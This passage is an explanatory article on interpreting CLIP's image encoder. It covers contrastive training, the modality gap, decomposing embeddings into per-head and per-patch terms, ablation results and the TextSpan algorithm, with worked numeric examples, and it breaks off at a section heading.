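# Decomposing CLIP's image representations into components described in words

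## CLIP's shared image-text space and the parts of its image encoder

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers called the image embedding. The other turns a text into a vector called the text embedding. Training moves each image's embedding closer to the embedding of its caption, so both networks map into a single vector space, the joint space. Because images and texts share this space, users can search or sort images with typed words, and developers have built image segmentation and image generation on CLIP's embeddings.

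An image embedding is a list of numbers that people can't interpret by reading it. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, describe it in words by splitting it into pieces and comparing the pieces with the embeddings of phrases. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) splits the embedding according to which part of the network produced each piece. Other methods rewrite the whole embedding as a sum of a few word embeddings. Both approaches depend on how CLIP learned its joint image-text space and how its image encoder builds an embedding.

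### Contrastive training

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. To cover many subjects, they drew up 500,000 search queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query.

They first trained a network to predict the caption from the image, but it learned slowly because people write very different things next to similar pictures. They then settled on the easier task of working out which text in a batch came with which image. When they replaced caption prediction with this task in the faster of their baselines, learning became about four times as efficient.

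CLIP measures how well an image and a text match by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A batch of $N$ image-text pairs gives $N \times N$ similarities. Training raises the $N$ similarities of true pairs and lowers the other $N^2 - N$. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step involved about a billion comparisons.

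Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write out the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For image $i$, with its embedding $x_i$ and the text embeddings $y_j$ all scaled to length 1, it is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

A symmetric term compares each text with all the images, and the full loss averages the two terms over the batch. The temperature $\tau$ is learned, and in CLIP it ended at 1/100. Dividing by it multiplies every similarity by 100, so a small lead in similarity becomes a large lead in probability.

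A toy example with three numbers per vector (real CLIP models have 512 or more) shows the arithmetic. Suppose a photograph of a dog on a beach has the image embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0). The caption "A photo of a dog." has the text embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), and "A photo of a beach." has (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity is just the dot product:

- dog: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 = 0.96
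- beach: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.64 + 0 = 0.872

Dividing the lead of 0.088 by the temperature gives 8.8, and $e^{8.8}$ is about 6,600. With only these two captions to choose from, the dog caption therefore gets more than 99.9% of the probability, even though the beach caption was not a bad match. The loss depends only on the differences between similarities, so it would stay the same if every similarity in the batch fell by 0.5.

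### Zero-shot classification

The same comparison lets CLIP classify images without labelled examples. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", embeds the sentences, and assigns an image to the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with it. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of images assigned to the right class. The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with 1.28 million labelled training examples. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% on it without using any of those examples, matching the original ResNet-50, a network trained on them.

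The wording of the text affects CLIP's classification accuracy. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone could mean either. The template above raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over class names alone, and averaging the text embeddings of 80 different templates raised it by another 3.5.

Radford and colleagues also found that zero-shot CLIP did badly on some tasks, including counting objects, classifying satellite images and judging the distance to the nearest car. These weaknesses affect how far phrases can be trusted to describe a vector. A vector can be compared with the embedding of "six people", but because CLIP counts poorly, there is less reason to trust that embedding as a measure of whether there are six people than to trust "dog" as a measure of whether there is a dog.

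### Inside the image encoder

Most of the CLIP models that researchers have decomposed use a vision transformer as their image encoder. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted the transformer from text to images in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* by treating small squares of an image like words.

The encoder first cuts the image into patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image with patches 14 pixels wide gives a 16-by-16 grid of 256 patches. A linear map turns each patch's pixels into a vector, and the encoder adds a learned position embedding that marks the patch's place in the grid. It then puts one more vector in front, the class token, which starts out the same for every image. The final state of the class token becomes the image embedding, so the patches can affect the embedding only through this token.

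These 257 vectors, or tokens, pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and then an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer), and each block adds its output to what was already there. With $Z^{l}$ for the tokens after layer $l$ and layer normalization left out for the moment,

$$\hat{Z}^{l} = Z^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attention}^{l}(Z^{l-1}), \qquad Z^{l} = \hat{Z}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l})$$

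The running sum is called the residual stream. Blocks only add to it, so even if a later block adds a vector that cancels an earlier one, both remain terms of the sum.

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. An attention block consists of 12 or 16 attention heads that work in parallel, and what one head adds to the class token is

$$\sum_{i} \alpha_i \, W_{VO} \, z_i$$

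Here $z_i$ is the vector of token $i$. The attention weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1 and set how much each token contributes to the head's output. They depend on the image. In the dog photograph, for example, one head might put most of its weight on the patches with fur. The value-output matrix $W_{VO}$ is a linear map, fixed after training, that transforms each token's vector.

The MLP block processes each token separately. A first matrix computes a few thousand hidden values from the token, a nonlinear function pushes negative values towards zero, and a second matrix maps the result back into the residual stream. Each hidden unit is a neuron. A neuron's output is its activation, a single number, times a fixed vector from the second matrix, so the block's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs plus a constant.

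Layer normalization comes before every block and once more at the end. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The division makes the result hard to treat as a sum, because the standard deviation depends on all the terms together. For the final normalization, Gandelsman and colleagues run the image through the network, record the mean and standard deviation, and then treat both as constants. This reduces normalization to a scaling plus a shift, so the terms still add up. But the recorded values come from the unaltered run, so the decomposition becomes approximate once someone changes a large term.

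The last step is a projection, a matrix that maps the class token into the joint space. In OpenAI's Large model it takes 1,024 numbers to 768, and in the Base models 768 to 512. Radford and colleagues chose a linear projection instead of the nonlinear one used in earlier work on contrastive learning because they saw no difference in training efficiency. The methods for describing heads and neurons in words rely on this linearity, though interpretability was not a reason for the choice.

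### Why the parts can be put into words

The final class token is a sum of what the heads and MLP blocks added to it. Because the map into the joint space is linear, it can be applied to each addition separately, and the resulting vectors add up to the image embedding (the next section gives the exact sum). The joint space also contains text embeddings, so a researcher can compute the dot product of one head's vector with the embedding of any phrase.

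Suppose that in the toy example the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0) came from two components, one adding (0.5, 0.1, −0.2) and the other (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Their dot products with the two captions are:

| | "A photo of a dog." | "A photo of a beach." |
|---|---|---|
| First component | 0.46 | 0.268 |
| Second component | 0.50 | 0.604 |
| Whole embedding | 0.96 | 0.872 |

The columns add up exactly. The first component favours the dog caption by 0.192 and the second favours the beach caption by 0.104, which gives the dog caption the same 0.088 lead as before. A reader who saw only the totals would not know that the two components favour different captions.

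A phrase's text direction is the direction of its embedding. Describing a component in words means finding the text directions along which its contribution is large or varies a lot. These descriptions may be wrong, because training compared only whole image embeddings with whole captions, and no term in the loss rewarded a single head's contribution for aligning with a phrase that describes it. The arithmetic guarantees that each component's contribution can be compared with a text direction and that the components' shares add up to the total, but experiments are needed to test whether the descriptions are correct.

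The most common experiment of this kind is mean-ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with its average over many images and measures the resulting loss, usually in zero-shot accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues average over ImageNet's validation images. The average is a better replacement than zero because a component may add much the same vector to every image's embedding. That vector doesn't help distinguish images, but removing it would shift all the embeddings and could hurt performance for reasons unrelated to the image being processed.

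In the toy example, suppose the first component's average over many photographs is (0.2, 0.1, 0). Replacing its original value, (0.5, 0.1, −0.2), with this average changes the embedding to (0.3, 0.8, 0.2). The embedding's dot product is now 0.72 with the dog caption and 0.788 with the beach caption, so the predicted class changes to beach. A component matters to the classifier if replacing it changes many predictions. If replacing it barely affects accuracy, the classifier didn't need the component's direct contribution for that task, though later layers may still have used its output.

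### The modality gap

Image and text embeddings lie in different regions of their shared space, a separation that Liang and colleagues named the modality gap. They measured a distance of 0.82 between the average embedding of 5,000 images and the average embedding of the 5,000 matching captions, in a space where every embedding has length 1. Training can leave this offset in place because the loss depends only on how similarities compare with one another.

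As of July 2026, the cause of the modality gap is still in dispute. Liang and colleagues argued that a deep network maps its outputs into a narrow cone even before training (pairs of outputs from an untrained ResNet had an average cosine similarity of 0.99), so two encoders start out in separate cones and contrastive training keeps them apart. However, *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) reports that the gap emerges even when training starts without one, and that only a few of the embedding's dimensions drive it. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to contrastive training itself and proposes the name "contrastive gap". *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still finds no mechanistic account of how the gap arises. Scale seems to reduce the gap. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), it shrinks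 roughly steadily as either encoder grows, with a small rise at the very top of the size range.

Whatever the cause, image embeddings share a large common offset that text embeddings lack, which complicates describing them in words. Methods that rebuild an image embedding from word embeddings first subtract the averages to remove this offset.

### The models behind the evidence

Nearly all the evidence comes from two families of models: OpenAI's CLIP models and those trained with OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation. OpenAI trained its models on a private collection of 400 million image-text pairs. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used OpenCLIP to train models on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web. LAION's largest English part, LAION-2B, holds 2.32 billion pairs.

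A model's name gives its size and patch width, so ViT-L/14 is the Large vision transformer with patches 14 pixels wide. The recurring sizes are Base, Large and Huge, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues defined. The last column lists the zero-shot accuracy that Cherti and colleagues measured for OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B.

| Model | Layers | Width of residual stream | Heads per layer | Neurons per layer | ImageNet accuracy |
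|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 768 | 12 | 3,072 | 70.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 4,096 | 75.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | 32 | 1,280 | 16 | 5,120 | 78.0% |

The Large model thus has 384 attention heads and 98,304 neurons. A person could read descriptions of all the heads in an afternoon, but describing the neurons requires automation.

OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and its OpenCLIP counterpart have the same architecture and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 75.5% against 75.2%. But given a caption from MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs, OpenAI's model ranks the right image in its top five 61.1% of the time, compared with 71.1% for OpenCLIP's. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data causes this gap. Two models with similar ImageNet accuracy can therefore differ a good deal in what they have learned, and a description of head 11 in layer 22 of one model is no evidence about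 what the head in that position does in the other.

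## Splitting an image embedding into layers, heads and patches

Gandelsman and colleagues split the sum accumulated in the final class token into terms, each corresponding to one layer, one attention head and one image patch. The derivation uses only the transformer's two update rules and the linearity of the projection, though layer normalization needs some extra care.

### The derivation

Write $[Z^{l}]_{cls}$ for the class token after layer $l$. Each layer adds two vectors to it, one from attention and one from the MLP block:

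$$[Z^{l}]_{cls} = [Z^{l-1}]_{cls} + [\mathrm{Attention}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{cls} + [\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l})]_{cls}$$

The first term on the right is the class token one layer earlier, and the same rule applies to it. Substituting repeatedly, down to layer 1, leaves the initial class token plus every vector that any block added to it. Multiplying by the projection matrix $P$ gives the embedding $M(I)$ of image $I$ in a network with $L$ layers:

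$$M(I) = P[Z^{0}]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P[\mathrm{Attention}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l})]_{cls}$$

For ViT-L/14, the image embedding is a sum of 49 vectors in the joint space: one from the initial class token, 24 from attention blocks and 24 from MLP blocks. Each block's vector is its direct effect, which is the part of its contribution to the final embedding that doesn't pass through any later component.

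The attention terms split further. A block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and each head's output is a weighted sum over tokens. With $H$ heads per layer and $N$ patches,

$$P[\mathrm{Attention}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{cls} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=0}^{N} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P \, \alpha_i^{l,h} \, W_{VO}^{l,h} \, z_i^{l-1}$$

The term $c_{i,l,h}$ is the vector of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$, multiplied by the value-output matrix of head $h$ and by the class token's attention weight on token $i$, then projected into the joint space. Token 0 is the class token, which also attends to itself, and the other tokens are patches. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 tokens, so a single image yields 98,688 of these vectors.

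That is too many to read, so in practice people add them up in one of two ways. Summing over tokens gives the contribution of a head, and summing over layers and heads gives the contribution of a patch:

$$c_{\text{head}}^{l,h} = \sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{\text{token}}^{i} = \sum_{l,h} c_{i,l,h}$$

The MLP terms cannot be split by patch in this way, because each MLP block computes its addition to the class token from that token alone.

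Researchers still use the formula with little change. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) applies it to all 384 heads of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) starts from the same sum, then examines the heads' weights. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) writes a similar sum for CLIP's convolutional encoders, which end in an attention layer.

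### A worked example

This example uses an encoder with two heads, two patches and a two-dimensional joint space, and ignores the MLP blocks and the class token. Head A contributes (3, 0) from patch 1 and (1, 0) from patch 2. Head B contributes (0, 1) from patch 1 and (0, 2) from patch 2. The image embedding is the sum of all four vectors, (4, 3), which has length 5.

The text embedding is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Its dot product with the image embedding is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, so the cosine similarity is 4.8 / 5 = 0.96. Dividing each vector's own dot product with the text by the same 5 gives that vector's share:

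| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Whole head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Head B | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Whole patch | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.96 |

The two heads contribute equally, though A draws mostly on patch 1 and B on patch 2. The right-hand column and the bottom row add up the same four numbers in different ways, so adding a head's share to a patch's share would count one of them twice. For example, adding 0.48 for head A to 0.52 for patch 1 would count head A's 0.36 from patch 1 twice.

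The shares also don't show how the similarity would change if a head were removed. Without head B, the embedding would be (4, 0), and its cosine similarity with the text would be 0.6. Subtracting B's share from the total gives 0.48 instead, because it ignores the fall in the embedding's length from 5 to 4. This change in length affects any claim about how much a similarity score depends on one head, but not which class scores highest for a given image, since every class's score is divided by the same length.

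### Layer normalization

The formulas so far leave out the normalization that sits between the last layer and the projection. For a class token $x$ it computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} * x \; - \; \left(\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} - \beta\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $*$ multiplies entry by entry. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ held at their recorded values, the first part is a fixed rescaling and the second a fixed shift. Gandelsman and colleagues fold the rescaling into $P$ and divide the shift equally among all the $c_{i,l,h}$.

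A small example shows how the sum stays exact after normalization. Let two components add (5, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 4, 0) to the class token, and set $\gamma$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0. The total is (5, 1, 5, 1), with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, so normalization turns it into (1, −1, 1, −1). Dividing each component by the total's standard deviation and subtracting 0.75 from each entry, which is half of the total shift of 1.5, gives (1.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) and (−0.75, −0.75, 1.25, −0.75). These add up to (1, −1, 1, −1).

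Suppose the second component had contributed nothing. The network would then normalize (5, 1, 1, 1) with that vector's own mean and deviation and get roughly (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), whereas the recorded constants give (1, −1, −1, −1). So the full sum exactly matches the embedding the network produced, but dropping a component's term from the sum doesn't give the exact embedding the network would have produced without that component.

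Dividing the shift equally is a convention. Subtracting each component's own mean (2 for the first and 1 for the second) before halving would give the same total, but the first component would be (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Nothing in the network makes one division more correct than the other. In ViT-L/14, the shift is divided among nearly a hundred thousand terms, so each share is small.

*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) derives the same decomposition but treats the shift as identical for all images. This is wrong because the shift contains $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which come from each image's own class token. This doesn't affect the total, but a little of the variation in one head's contribution across images comes from the shift rather than the head itself.

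The normalization before each block changes the block's input but not how its output is added, so the only correction is to replace $z_i^{l-1}$ with its normalized version in the formula for $c_{i,l,h}$.

### Which layers contribute directly

Most of the sum's many terms matter little for classification. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this with mean-ablation on three OpenCLIP models. They replaced the direct effects of all MLP blocks at once with their averages and left the rest of the sum unchanged. Peng and colleagues ran a similar test on four OpenCLIP models, and another in which they averaged all the attention terms instead. The table gives zero-shot ImageNet accuracy in percent, with the first group's results in the 2023 columns and the second group's in the 2025 columns.

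| Model | 2023: unaltered | 2023: MLPs averaged | 2025: unaltered | 2025: MLPs averaged | 2025: attention averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | – | – | 65.63 | 64.52 | 0.18 |
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 68.58 | 67.73 | 0.13 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.01 | 73.22 | 0.05 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.40 | 75.36 | 0.03 |

Removing the image-specific part of the attention terms leaves nothing useful, since random guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1% accuracy. Removing the same part of the MLP terms lowers accuracy by about one to three percentage points. The two groups' results support the same conclusion about the MLP blocks, but they differ most on ViT-B/16, where the loss is 3.2 points in one test and 0.9 in the other, possibly because Peng and colleagues averaged over each batch rather than the whole validation set.

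Gandelsman and colleagues then replaced the direct effects of the first attention layer with their averages, then those of the first two layers, and so on. Accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four layers, and then it collapsed. Attempts to describe CLIP's heads in words have therefore concentrated on those four layers, which hold 64 of the 384 heads in ViT-L/14. A similar pattern appears outside OpenCLIP. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) found that the strongest direct effects in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 come from the last three of its 12 attention layers.

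The term for what the class token passes to itself through attention ($i = 0$ in the sum) also matters little. Replacing it with its average lowers accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points. With both this term and all the MLP terms averaged, ViT-L/14 still reaches 73.87% accuracy, so the direct contributions of the 256 patches account for almost all of the classifier's accuracy. Researchers can therefore treat the embedding as a sum over places in the image.

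Peng and colleagues report that averaging the *initial* class token as well loses 0.3 to 0.7 points. This is puzzling because the initial class token is the same for every image, so it already equals its average. The loss may come from the per-image rescaling in the final normalization, or they may have measured the class token's attention to itself.

### Why a small direct effect can hide a large role

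The ablations changed terms in the final sum without rerunning the network, so every later layer still received the original outputs. The results therefore don't show that the MLP blocks and the early attention layers do little.

An MLP block halfway up ViT-L/14 processes 257 tokens, but its direct effect includes only what it adds to the class token. What it adds to the 256 patch tokens can reach the embedding only if a later attention head moves it into the class token. The decomposition then counts that contribution as the head's, because the MLP block's output is already part of the $z_i$ that the head takes as input. The direct effect is the whole effect only for the last MLP block, because no attention layer follows it and the network discards the final patch tokens.

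The ablation by Peng and colleagues shows that the MLP blocks write little image-specific information directly into the output, but it doesn't measure what they write into the patches. It therefore can't support their inference that the blocks mainly normalize and rescale features. In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues averaged the effects that the neurons of one MLP layer in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 have through later attention layers, and accuracy dropped to 29.6%.

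An even smaller set of neurons can strongly affect accuracy. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, identified ten neurons in the early layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, out of 36,864 in the whole model, and set their activations to zero. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%, even though the early layers have little direct effect on the image embedding.

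Setting activations to zero is a harsher intervention than averaging them, so some of the damage could be an artefact of the method. But when Jiang and colleagues instead moved the ten neurons' high activations to an extra blank token that corresponds to no part of the image, accuracy stayed at 71.3%, the same as in the unedited model. Later layers evidently need some token to carry these activations, but its position matters little. This dependence would not show up in a head-by-head list of direct effects.

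### What a patch's contribution contains

The term $c_{\text{token}}^{i}$ is what the heads read from token $i$, which can differ from what the pixels in square $i$ contribute. By the late layers, that token has passed through many rounds of attention, which could have added information from every other patch.

In the worked example, suppose an earlier layer had copied content from patch 2 into patch 1, and head A then read that content from patch 1. The table would be the same. The decomposition would still attribute the 0.36 to patch 1, because it starts from the token as it enters the layer and doesn't trace where the token's content came from.

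This happens in real models, most visibly in outlier tokens, which are patch tokens with unusually large vectors. They tend to appear in uniform areas such as plain background. The ten neurons that Jiang and colleagues found create these tokens. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) summarizes earlier tests in which such tokens were poor inputs for tasks that need local detail, such as predicting the patch's position or reconstructing its pixels, but worked well when a classifier had to identify the image's content from a single token.

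Jiang and colleagues measured how well single tokens predict an image's class in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without text. A linear classifier that saw only an outlier token reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 85.6% it reached with the class token. With an ordinary token from the centre of the image, it reached 73.3%. That last figure is partly due to photographers tending to put the subject in the middle, but the token for one small patch still carries a lot of information about the image.

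Outlier tokens also draw strong attention from the class token, so a patch of empty sky can contribute heavily towards "dog". The problem may be worse in larger models. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) reports that patch tokens represent the overall output faithfully in smaller vision transformers but not in larger ones. The 73.87% that ViT-L/14 keeps on patch contributions alone doesn't establish whether this is true of CLIP, because that figure includes the contributions of outlier tokens.

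The mixing is far from complete, however. Gandelsman and colleagues used patch contributions to separate objects from their backgrounds, which would fail if every token held the same blend of the whole image. A map of patch contributions is therefore reasonable evidence about which region matters. For a single patch, especially one in a blank area, changing its pixels and running the network again is a safer test.

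## Describing an attention head by the texts its outputs vary along

We can compare a head's contribution to one image's representation with any phrase, but one image is not enough to describe the head. If the head adds something close to "a photo of a dog" to the representations of dogs, teapots and mountains alike, it isn't detecting dogs.

Gandelsman and colleagues therefore look for texts along which a head's output varies from image to image. Their algorithm, TextSpan, takes a large pool of candidate texts and a head's outputs over many images, and returns a short ordered list of texts from the pool. For one head in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, the list begins with "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", which suggests that the head's output depends on shape.

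### The algorithm

Let $c_1, \dots, c_K$ be the head's outputs for $K$ images and $c_{\text{avg}}$ their average. The variance that a set of texts $\mathcal{T}$ explains is

$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\| \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\text{avg}}) \right\|^2$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ maps a vector to the nearest point that a weighted sum of the text embeddings in $\mathcal{T}$ can reach. The goal is the set of $m$ texts with the largest $V$. Trying every set is hopeless, since a pool of 3,498 texts contains more than four quadrillion sets of five. TextSpan picks one text at a time instead:

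1. Stack the $K$ outputs as the rows of a matrix $C$. In ViT-L/14 each row has 768 numbers.
2. Embed the candidate texts and project each embedding into the span of $C$, which is the set of vectors that weighted sums of the head's outputs can produce. The projected texts are the rows of a matrix $R$.
3. Compute $D = RC^T$, the inner product of every text with every output. Each row of $D$ holds one text's $K$ scores.
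4. Choose the text whose scores have the largest variance. Call its row $r_*$.
5. Remove that direction from every output, replacing $c_k$ with $c_k - \frac{\langle c_k, r_* \rangle}{\|r_*\|^2} r_*$, and add the removed part to a running reconstruction of the outputs.
6. Remove the same direction from every text in $R$, and return to step 3 until the list has $m$ texts.

Adding the same vector to all of a head's outputs would shift all of a text's scores by the same amount and leave their variance unchanged, so TextSpan's results don't reflect whatever the head adds equally to every image's representation.

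High variance along a text's direction also doesn't show whether the images score unusually high or unusually low on that text. A text about dogs can come first in the list because dog photographs score very high on it or because some other kind of image scores very low, and the list names only one end of each axis. Gandelsman and colleagues checked the high end by retrieving the images whose head outputs had the largest inner products with a text. They report that the images matched the text in most cases for three randomly chosen heads, with ten texts each.

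### How it differs from principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of largest variance without requiring them to come from texts. Its first component is the unit-length direction along which the outputs vary most, its second is the direction of largest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. A standard matrix computation gives all the components exactly, and no other $m$ directions explain more variance than the first $m$ components.

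A principal component is a list of 768 numbers, and even the text closest to it may be too far away to describe it well. TextSpan explains less of the variance than principal components do, but every direction it returns comes from a text in the pool. It picks texts greedily, so it can miss the best set. For example, a text that lies between two useful directions may score highest in the first round, even if two other texts would have explained more variance together.

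### A worked example

Suppose a head has two-dimensional outputs, which for four images are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is zero. The pool has three texts, represented by unit vectors: "beach" at (1, 0), "harbour" at (0.8, 0.6) and "boat" at (0, 1).

The scores of "harbour" are 1.6, −1.6, 0.6 and −0.6. The average of their squares is 1.46. The same calculation gives 2 for "beach" and 0.5 for "boat", so TextSpan picks "beach" first. It then removes the direction (1, 0) from everything. The outputs become (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the texts change as follows:

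| Text | First round | Variance | Second round | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "beach" | (1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "harbour" | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.46 | (0, 0.6) | 0.18 |
| "boat" | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |

"Boat" comes second, and the two texts together explain all the variance. PCA would find the same two directions here, but without names for them.

Step 6 keeps the removals from interfering with one another. If TextSpan had left "harbour" at (0.8, 0.6) and then chosen it in the second round, removing it from the output (0, 1) would leave (−0.48, 0.64), which again has a component along "beach" that the first round had removed.

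The same step makes later entries in a list harder to interpret. From the second entry on, a text labels only what remains of its embedding after TextSpan removes the earlier directions, and that remainder may not match the text's meaning. If the pool had no text for "boat", for example, TextSpan would return "beach" and "harbour", but the second direction would be (0, 1), whose cosine similarity with the original embedding of "harbour" is only 0.6. A reader who saw only the two texts might wrongly conclude that the head distinguishes two kinds of coast.

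### Whether the algorithm favours long texts

In the second round, "harbour" and "boat" point in exactly the same direction, and removing either would leave nothing to explain. "Boat" scores higher only because its remaining vector is longer. In general, the score in step 4 is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\langle r, c_k \rangle) = \|r\|^2 \times (\text{variance of the outputs along the direction of } r)$$

whereas the explained variance $V$ depends only on directions. The published algorithm therefore does favour texts with long projections, and it doesn't quite maximize in each round the quantity it sets out to maximize.

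This preference is reasonable if all the text embeddings start with the same length. A head's outputs lie inside their own span, so step 2 doesn't change their inner products with a text. The first-round score is therefore the variance in how much the head raises or lowers an image's inner product with that text. A longer projection means that more of the text's embedding lies in the span of the head's outputs. In the example, "boat" lies entirely along the remaining direction and "harbour" only partly, so "boat" is the better label. Dividing by length would make the two scores equal and might put "harbour" on the list.

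Unequal starting lengths would be a fault, because cosine similarity ignores length and so the length of a raw text embedding should not affect the description. If "harbour" entered the example with length 1.2, its first score would rise from 1.46 to 2.10, and TextSpan would choose it ahead of "beach". The pseudocode that Gandelsman and colleagues published does not rescale the texts, so anyone who reruns the method, with their released code or a new implementation, should make sure that the texts have equal length before the first round.

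Other choices in the algorithm matter more for some heads than for others. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) compares TextSpan with orthogonal matching pursuit, an older greedy method that approximates a single vector by a few entries from a dictionary. TextSpan works on the whole matrix of a head's outputs, so the comparison replaces this matrix with its first principal component before running the older method. Each method selects five texts per head, and the agreement score is

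$$Z = \frac{|\mathrm{sim} - \mu|}{\sigma}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between the two selections, $\mu$ is the average similarity of TextSpan's selection to the whole dictionary, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Subtracting $\mu$ matters because even unrelated text embeddings can be fairly similar.

For head 8 of layer 22, the agreement is almost 5 standard deviations from that average, and the two lists are nearly the same. For head 8 of layer 20, the lists share only some broad themes. One likely reason is that a single direction captures most of the variation in the layer 22 head but not in the layer 20 head. When a head's variation is spread over many directions, five texts from either method describe only a small part of what it does.

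### Where the texts come from

TextSpan can return only texts from its pool. Gandelsman and colleagues built theirs by asking ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short, generic descriptions that together would cover almost any image. They gave it examples such as "Wildlife in their natural habitat" and "An image with cold green tones". After looking at the first results, they asked it for more texts on patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. The final pool had 3,498 sentences.

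Extending the pool this way affects how specialized a head looks. For one head, the top five texts all have the form "A photo with the letter ...", with the letters V, F, D, T and X. If the pool had contained only one sentence about letters, the other four places would have gone to other topics, and the same head would have looked less specialized. Adding sentences doesn't change whether a head's outputs vary with letters, but it makes it risky to compare how coherent two heads' lists are when one topic has dozens of sentences in the pool and the other has two.

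Gandelsman and colleagues also instructed ChatGPT not to be too specific. This favours general properties such as texture, colour and setting over particular things, so a head that separates spaniels from terriers may get a description of fur. The researchers give three possible reasons why some heads have no clear role. The pool may lack a description that fits the head, the head may have no coherent role, or it may have one only in combination with other heads.

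TextSpan can choose a text that doesn't make sense, because it uses only the texts' vectors, and CLIP's text encoder assigns a vector to any string. The first text for head 3 of layer 20 is "Intrica wood carvingte", apparently a garbled version of "Intricate wood carving", followed by "Image snapped in Spain" and a sentence about Bora Bora.

TextSpan gives a list of texts for each head but does not assign a concept label such as "shapes", as *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) points out. Gandelsman and colleagues read the lists and labelled the heads by hand. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applies TextSpan to Base and Large models from both OpenAI and OpenCLIP, which produces too many lists to label comfortably by hand. It instead uses ChatGPT, with examples in the prompt, to name the property that the texts in each list share. ChatGPT has only the texts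 to go on when it labels a head, so it may find a common theme in texts that describe the head badly.

### The accuracy test

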